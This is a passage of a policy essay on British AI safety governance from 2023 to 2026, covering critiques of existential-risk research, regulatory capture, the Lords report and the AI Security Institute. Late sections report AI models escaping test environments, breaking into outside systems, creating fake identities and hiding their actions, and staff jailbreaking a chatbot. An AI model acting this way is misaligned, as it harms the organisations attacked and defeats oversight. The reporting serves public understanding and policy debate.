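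Cremer and Kemp, who worked in existential risk research themselves, criticised the field's philosophy and methods in *Democratising Risk*. They argued that researchers had neglected what other fields know about assessing risk and had sorted dangers into arbitrary categories. They also feared that people who believe the stakes are enormous may support dangerous measures to prevent a catastrophe. They proposed separating the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, so that people with different values could work together on the practical questions.

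Carla Zoe Cremer also wrote on the EA Forum that the paper had been hard to publish. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that senior scholars had privately told them researchers could lose their funding for criticising central figures in effective altruism. This is one side's account, and it doesn't show that any donor would have punished them. But researchers who fear losing their grants may keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified, especially when two groups of donors pay for so much of the field. However, Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at CSER, and neither centre stopped them from publishing.

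Researchers also had practical reasons for working outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths. They could post a result on a forum the same day, while peer review can take so long that the model studied is out of date. Another reason was cost, since less than a decade ago a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors, but by 2023, as the House of Lords committee heard, high computing costs were putting such work increasingly out of universities' reach. Academics who wanted to study the largest models needed help from a company, a rich donor or the government.

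An insular group can also be right, and officials badly underestimated new infectious diseases before Covid-19 despite consulting widely. Even if critics are right that ministers listened to too few people, that does not settle whether AI is dangerous.

### The argument about eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go much further than Ahmed and colleagues. They coined the word "TESCREAL" for seven movements they regard as a single bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. Supporters of several of the other movements look forward to superhuman AI or to settling space.

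Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research group. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents her 2024 paper with Torres as an answer to why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that the moral outlook behind much of this effort comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They believe that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people building these systems, and that these people harm marginalised groups and centralise power while talking about safety and the good of humanity.

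Some of the history is sound. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. In January 2023 Bostrom, FHI's founder, apologised for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s. The email is better evidence than Huxley's career because Bostrom shaped the modern field.

The argument is weak because it relies so heavily on association. Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, but that does not make wildlife conservation a eugenic project. The TESCREAL label also groups people with opposing aims. It could cover a company director racing to build superhuman AI, a campaigner trying to ban it, and a donor to malaria charities who has no interest in either. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan calls the beliefs "loosely connected" and questions whether the label is informative.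 The article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, but readers can judge the objection on its merits.

The label is even less useful for judging British policy, because people can support a measure such as DNA screening without sharing any of these beliefs. The criticism would be much stronger with evidence that the beliefs had changed a decision, for instance that officials had cared less about harm to disabled people because their advisers cared more about future generations. Gebru and Torres were writing about the AI industry and its ideas, so their history cannot show whether these beliefs affected decisions in Whitehall.

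Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, separate from their argument about eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) explains their concern about systems with "undefined" applications. Engineers can test a bridge or a medicine because they know what it is for, but they have no comparable way to test a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build tools for specific tasks.

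Some people who fear human extinction would agree with much of this. Stuart Russell, who signed the letter asking for a pause in AI training, told the Lords committee that existing security methods were ineffective because developers were trying to "make AI systems safe as opposed to trying to make safe AI systems". Gebru and Russell disagree about which dangers deserve most attention, but both think developers are building systems they cannot properly test.

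### Whether the agenda serves AI companies

Andrea Miotti, founder of the London campaign group ControlAI, is among those who have alleged regulatory capture in AI policy, meaning that the industry has gained control over the rules meant to restrain it. Miotti takes the risk of extinction seriously, and his group wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Some of the people most worried about AI therefore also distrust the companies that talk about its dangers.

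The Lords committee said regulatory capture could happen in two ways. Companies might lobby for rules that suit them, or officials who lack technical knowledge might rely on a small group of private experts and absorb their assumptions, even if everyone acts in good faith. The second is easier to imagine in Britain, where the science department had only one researcher with frontier AI experience when Ian Hogarth took over the Taskforce. The committee also warned of groupthink, in which one dominant view is not systematically challenged.

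Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied this problem more generally in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a way for companies to gain influence, thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts reflect informed opinions and do not measure influence. The experts mainly worried that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

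This criticism differs from the familiar complaint about licences and fits Britain's voluntary agreements better. If the leading companies captured British policy, they did so by avoiding legal duties. That is hard to blame on CLTR and GovAI, because people at both organisations had argued for binding rules.

Witnesses who warned the Lords about regulatory capture also had interests at stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, said large AI businesses must not form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. The firm had a commercial reason to oppose strict rules, and the largest developers might have had a reason to welcome them. Those developers had their Frontier Model Forum, while Meta and IBM backed the AI Alliance, which promotes open science. Officials who rejected one group's advice could easily have ended up serving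 the other group's interests.

The critics' best evidence about donors concerns Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. The main donors to CLTR and GovAI therefore had stakes in a company that British officials were trying to oversee. A think tank might hesitate to recommend a policy that would badly damage its main donor's investment.

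Open Philanthropy replies that its grantees support regulation that AI companies oppose. One example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to legal action. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. California's governor vetoed the bill.

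Open Philanthropy's reply persuasively counters the claim that its grantees simply work for the industry. It is less persuasive about Anthropic, whose position was much closer to the grantees'. It also cannot rule out a subtler kind of capture, in which advisers and companies agree on the main problem and argue only about how strict the solution should be.

### Whether existential risk crowds out present harms

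Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, argued in *New Scientist* in 2023 that claims about superintelligent AI threatening humanity are frightening mainly because they distract from real, present issues. Part of this argument's appeal is that it puts responsibility back on people. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, people who picture AI as a rogue machine may forget to ask who chose to sell and buy that software.

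Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract the public from the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how worried the participants were about different risks.

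Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Emma Hoes says in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

Hoes seems unlikely to have favoured the people her findings cleared, since she announced them by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to that phrase but otherwise welcomes the study. It treats the finding as an example of a general rule that worrying about one danger from AI usually goes together with worrying about others.

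The experiments are good evidence that concern about extinction does not distract the public from other AI harms, at least in the short term, but they are poor evidence about ministers. Survey respondents can say they are very worried about both extinction and biased software, while ministers have to choose what to put in a speech and whom to meet. Each roundtable on frontier risks at the Bletchley summit left one fewer for other subjects. The participants also saw only a few headlines, whereas officials spent months hearing about frontier AI from colleagues, companies and other governments.

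In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. In their view, campaigns based on existential risk had not produced lasting public support.

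If this is right, voter demand did not lead Rishi Sunak to take up extreme risk in 2023, and the warnings must have reached him mainly through scientists, company executives, advisers and the press. This supports the critics' view that a fairly small group set the agenda, but weakens their claim that the same group distracted the public.

Government spending is a better test of ministers' priorities than a survey. In her reply to the Lords committee, Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, gave figures that make it possible to compare safety with other AI spending. Donelan (2024) put the government's total investment in AI since 2014 at more than £3.5 billion, including:

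- £1.5 billion for computing infrastructure
- £370 million for AI companies, through the British Business Bank
- £290 million for skills
- £100 million for the AI Safety Institute
- £100 million for a programme to help businesses adopt AI

The institute's share of the total is about 3%, but this understates its importance because its £100 million covered only two financial years. At about £50 million a year, it cost around a seventh of the government's average annual investment in AI. Ministers were still spending far more on growth than on safety.

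The Lords committee mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a £400,000 programme on present harms run by a government unit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Safety Institute's initial £100 million was 250 times as much. The challenge was only one programme, and the government also paid for university research on trustworthy AI. The institute itself was supposed to study social harms too. Even so, the gap gives critics a reasonable basis for complaining about priorities.

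The spending figures still don't prove that safety took money away from work on fairness. Without the change in policy, the Taskforce's £100 million would probably have gone towards building and using AI, as ministers first intended, and that might not have helped people harmed by unfair software either.

The meaning of "safety" is also disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that many people in the field talk as if safety were mainly about catastrophes from future systems. They prefer a simple definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, because it lets people judge work on bias, privacy and loss of control on its merits. Their definition would also make it harder for a department to announce a large AI safety budget and spend nearly all of it on one kind of danger.

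### The Lords report of February 2024

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by Baroness Stowell, opened its inquiry into large language models in July 2023 and published its report in February 2024. It heard 41 expert witnesses and examined likely developments over the next three years. The committee praised the Bletchley summit but concluded that the government's attention was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

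Their evidence included a timeline of 2023. It showed that the Taskforce's purpose had changed and that the government had disbanded two older sources of advice within about two months, the AI Council in July and CDEI's advisory board in September. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, said the government had wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. That may be true, but the most prominent remaining advisers were those on the Taskforce's board, three of whom were security officials.

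Witnesses disagreed about how much the government's approach had changed. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had served on the AI Council, said the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes better use of data, thought large technology companies had shaped the summit's narrow agenda. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the work was still balanced even though the public rhetoric had changed. Camrose accepted that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. Donelan's spending figures mostly support McLean, but rhetoric also matters because companies and civil servants take it as a guide to what ministers want.

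The committee's idea of balance would not have satisfied all the critics. The peers asked for more work on bias, disinformation and data protection, but put more emphasis on commercial opportunity, including computing power, skills and help for university start-ups. Critics who wanted very different things from Sunak, such as a trade unionist and a venture capitalist, could both quote the report against him.

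The peers wrote in their summary that concerns about existential risk were "exaggerated" and must not distract policymakers. They were more cautious in their detailed discussion, where they judged it almost certain that no such catastrophe would happen within three years and highly likely that none would happen within ten, but accepted a remote chance in the longer term. Few of the people they were criticising would have predicted extinction by 2027. Anyone assessing risks over only three years will usually conclude that remote dangers can wait. The old national risk assessment had the same problem with its two-year horizon.

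The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took smaller catastrophes more seriously than existential risks. Using the categories of the National Risk Register, it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 1,000 people in Britain or cost tens of billions of pounds. The committee thought such an event unlikely within three years but could not rule it out, and it was concerned that officials had no agreed warning signs for one. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop these immediately. It also called for mandatory tests of the riskiest models and said relying on voluntary commitments would be "naïve".

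These recommendations are close to what people at CLTR and GovAI had proposed, and stricter than anything Sunak had done. The committee therefore rejected the emphasis on extinction but accepted many of the practical proposals that came with it.

The peers' footnotes show how hard it was to write about AI without drawing on the network. They cited posts from the EA Forum and its sister site the Alignment Forum, papers by FHI and GovAI, and the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks. They took estimates of future training costs from Epoch, a research group that Open Philanthropy funds. These citations support the claim by Ahmed and colleagues that the community's work reaches policymakers outside it. They also suggest that the work was useful, because the peers had no wish to promote its conclusions.

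The peers also cited Politico's article about "Silicon Valley doomers" when they reported that critics found talk of catastrophe distracting, so the article and that passage are not independent pieces of evidence. They called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" based on witnesses' warnings and wider trends, but did not identify a British rule that a company had captured.

The government replied in April 2024. The table compares some of the main recommendations with its answers.

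| What the committee wanted | How the government replied |
|---|---|
| More emphasis on innovation and opportunity | It was already balancing safety and innovation |
| Competition as an explicit aim of AI policy | A new bill would give the competition regulator more powers |
| Red teams and outside critics to prevent capture and groupthink | No specific answer |
| Public confirmation within six months that senior appointees had dealt with conflicts of interest | Researchers joining the institute had to declare conflicts |
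| Ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers | The institute would appoint a range of experts on AI and society |
| Mandatory tests of the riskiest models | Binding rules might be necessary, but ministers would not rush to legislate |

In her answer on conflicts of interest, Donelan covered only what staff must tell the department, although the committee had asked what the department would tell the public. She did not answer the question on groupthink, which is more surprising because some parts of government already used red teams to challenge their own decisions, and adopting the practice would have been easy. It would also have given ministers who believed their advice was sound a way to show it.

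Stowell (2024) replied on 2 May. She welcomed signs of "far-sighted thinking", but Computer Weekly reported that she criticised the government for doing too little to protect competition and guard against capture in important public bodies. Donelan, the science secretary, again defended the strategy as balanced in a letter of 16 May. Six days later Sunak called a general election. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that peers debated the committee's findings on 21 November, by which time a Labour government was responsible for answering them.

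## The AI Safety Institute after the change of government in 2024

Rishi Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, eight months after he launched the AI Safety Institute. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute when it could easily have closed it or given its staff different work, which suggests that official interest in extreme AI risk did not depend on Sunak and his advisers. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and removed bias from its remit, but kept its research on loss of control. Labour had also promised a law on the most powerful models, but had still not introduced it when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026.

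### What Labour inherited

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science department's founding paper, gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced models, do safety research and pass information between governments, companies and the public. The first tests would cover four areas:

- the help that a model could give to criminals and weapon-makers
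- harm to society, including biased answers, discrimination and loss of trust in institutions
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack
- loss of control, for instance through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

The institute is not a regulator. Under the 2023 paper, its staff would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. If they found that a chatbot could help someone plan a cyber attack, they could tell the company and ministers, but the company could still release it.

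Sunak's government promised to repeat the AI Safety Institute's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. A new chancellor could have used that condition to cut its funding. The institute was also still small. In May 2024 it reported that it had just over 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release.

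Labour let the AI Safety Institute grow. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, put its staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. The staff figure includes non-researchers, so it overstates the growth since 2024. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, said the American equivalent receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. That implies about £60 million a year for the institute, slightly more than under Sunak.

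Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the institute's staff kept testing models before release. In late 2024, they and their American counterparts tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best sign of continuity is the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that the project would fund 60 pieces of research, and that partners' contributions had helped bring its total funding to £27 million. *Future Proof* had recommended funding this kind of research in 2021. A Labour government provided some of that funding nearly five years later, which is hard to explain by Sunak's personal enthusiasm.

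### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Labour's first science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute, days after Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also created a team to study criminal uses of AI with the Home Office, and announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The partnership gave ministers another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose models the institute was testing.

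| Subject | Remit in November 2023 | Remit from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | Included, with a new team on crime |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Left to the science department |

Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities that the institute's staff had "always focused on". This contradicts the founding paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the first things to test. His claim more closely matches the results the staff published in May 2024, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Kyle seems mostly to have dropped a plan to test for bias and discrimination rather than closed an established programme.

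The institute's broad remit was one of the few things in Sunak's policy that addressed the complaints unions and charities had made about Bletchley. Kyle removed bias from that remit, which was the issue that concerned them most. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, he said that his department was dealing with bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the £400,000 programme whose size the Lords had noted a year earlier.

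Rachovitsa, a lawyer at the University of Nottingham, criticises the change on human rights grounds in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She argues that Britain moved away from AI safety to match the priorities of the new American administration. She found that the institute's public pages had replaced "societal impacts" with the vaguer "societal resilience" and had lost a reference to public accountability. She also reports that Britain and the United States tried to rename the international network of safety institutes, and that the other members refused. They seem to have given way later, because by February 2026 the institute was calling the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

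Part of Rachovitsa's argument depends on what "security" means. She defines AI security as protecting models and infrastructure from outside attack, and on that definition the institute would have abandoned most of its work. But Kyle used the word for anything that might threaten the country, including a model that escapes human control. Her criticism is much stronger on discrimination, where ministers openly narrowed the remit, although the institute did not give up social questions altogether. In 2026 it began a project on the social effects of AI voices.

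People worried about extinction had less reason to object. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In his letter to Onwurah, he warned that some risks might come from the models themselves. Although he wanted to distance himself from the longtermists, he had kept the subject they cared about most and dropped one that mattered more to their critics. The safety campaigners' main complaint against Labour was about legislation.

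### The law that ministers promised

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. The bill would have legally required companies to submit their models for testing, as they had agreed to do voluntarily at Bletchley (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

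Growth soon took priority. In January 2025 Starmer published an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which focused on investment and adoption. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Onwurah's committee asked Patrick Vallance, by then science minister, whether the delay was a response to American criticism of European regulation. The sources may have been wrong about the motive, but no bill followed. Late in 2025, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, by a Labour supporter of an international ban on superintelligence, blamed "competing priorities". According to Westminster Brief, when a peer raised the same subject in January 2026, the government still preferred to rely on existing regulators, informed by the institute's findings.

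Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Andrea Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, then drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by getting round or displacing the human authorities. Its definition has the same weakness as the 2023 definition of frontier AI, because it depends on what an unbuilt system might do. The bill tries to address this by letting the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as unlikely to get far without government support, and notes that ministers had also rejected a "kill switch" for emergencies.

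Without a law, developers could withhold models from the institute, and the *Financial Times* reported the same month that Anthropic had withheld its latest. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* carried a Cabinet Office spokesperson's reply that the institute still worked with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the latest models. Testing had resumed by 12 October, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under examination.

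Six months earlier, the institute had been the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff had earned that access through good work, but decisions in Washington and San Francisco could still take it away. A British law might not have helped much against an order from the American government, but it would have given ministers something to enforce against a company that wanted to sell its models in Britain.

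Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets rules for essential services, to cover loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Sobel's supporters want a ban on superintelligence and Polo's institute has long worked on present harms, but by late 2026 both were asking ministers for binding rules.

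### What CLTR asked for

CLTR's requests had mixed results under Labour. In June 2024, just before the election, it asked the government to set up a reporting system for AI incidents. It wanted officials to record failures in the government's own use of AI, find out which incidents no regulator would hear about, and build a team that could investigate them. More than two years later, Narayan was still considering how incident reporting might work. Polo warned that the duty to report might fall only on operators of essential services, as the victims of an incident, and not on the companies that built the AI.

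The government most clearly refused CLTR on the risk registers, where officials continued to class AI as a chronic risk. CLTR had also urged the government in 2023 to prepare to regulate frontier models, and Labour promised to do so but then let the matter drop. CLTR had more success with measures that ministers could take without the consent of Parliament or the companies, such as funding research and hiring experts. The experts included Jade Leung, formerly on CLTR's board. In September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

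### How speculative the risks look now

The open letter of October 2023 dismissed the risks on the Bletchley agenda as remote and speculative. Officials partly agreed, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called humanity completely losing control of AI the "most unlikely but extreme risk". The institute's main achievement has been to produce public evidence on whether AI could carry out a serious cyber attack or help someone make a weapon, since there was little before.

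Its first general report came out in December 2025. The UK government summary compares models from 2023 with those of 2025:

- On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, success rose from under 9% to around 50%.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, it rose from below 5% to over 40%.
- One model completed a cyber task that would normally need up to ten years' experience.
- Models helped people without training to succeed at laboratory work that had been beyond them.

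The institute also measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction, based on the time a person would need. In its December report, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 staff had cut the estimated doubling time to under five months. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second.

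The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave more encouraging results on safeguards. Experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as to break those of another model released six months earlier. This comparison covered two models and certain kinds of malicious request, and the institute's staff still found weaknesses in every system they tested. The New York Times reporter watched four staff members get a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax by sending it thousands of automated prompts, though a recipe is still some way from a weapon.

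In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, and the model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a well-guarded bank would be harder to break into. The institute claimed only "significant improvement" on such simulations. Ministers cited its analysis that month when they warned business leaders about AI and cyber attacks (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

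In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations during tests, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with a partner about internet access. Together with the laboratory findings, these incidents make the 2023 complaint much less convincing on misuse and cyber attacks.

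It has held up better on catastrophic loss of control. The institute tests models for abilities they would need to evade people, including simplified versions of copying themselves to other computers, and some of these abilities are improving. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted that in the December report the signs of autonomy appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had spontaneously behaved harmfully. However, Eastern Eye reports that in 2026 the staff found systems attempting cyber attacks, creating fake identities and hiding what they had done, without instructions to do so.

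Even in these results, breaking the rules of a test is far from permanently escaping human control. To escape, a model would also have to resist being switched off, obtain computing power and keep going while companies and governments tried to stop it. No test has combined all of these steps. The House of Lords Library still describes the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents as highly uncertain.

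Test results also cannot settle who should have been at Bletchley. The unions' members might have asked for different tests, such as one that checks whether software that ranks employees treats older workers unfairly. Nobody at the institute now has the job of running such tests.

### Burnham and the institute's letter

Burnham is an even better test than Starmer of whether this policy needs a sympathetic prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) says he took office promising to deal with living costs, social care and the regions, and that few of his priorities seemed to involve technology. He abolished the science department in his first week. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake" in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.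 Burnham went ahead despite criticism from these two, who had been among the most influential people in the 2023 policy but were now outside the government or at its edge.

The institute benefited from this. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* moved it to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister, and Narayan gained the right to attend cabinet. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister that place. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) described the institute as the anchor of Britain's international role on AI and the product of three years' work under both parties. Luke Cavanaugh was a summer fellow at GovAI, so the praise came partly from the network that had wanted such a body.

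On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI had reached a "tipping point". He read from a letter that the institute had sent him that weekend. In it, the institute said it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but described itself as "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the letter as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute's main worry was that companies were using AI to build their next models and might eventually do so with no human involvement. This is a forecast based on a trend, and it goes beyond what the institute's tests have measured directly.

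A cyber attack the week before had also given Burnham a more immediate reason to act. It forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI risks. Sunak had likewise acted in 2023 after ChatGPT and the scientists' warnings.

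Burnham's proposals also resembled Sunak's. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain leads in 2027, to agree to them as a "Manchester Compact". The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of the money is for the kind of work the institute does.

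He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent testing, but announced no law requiring them to accept it. A parliamentary committee had already written to ministers to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. In the same letter, the committee's chair raised a concern about Clifford, who now chaired the government's research agency ARIA and had taken a global lobbying job.
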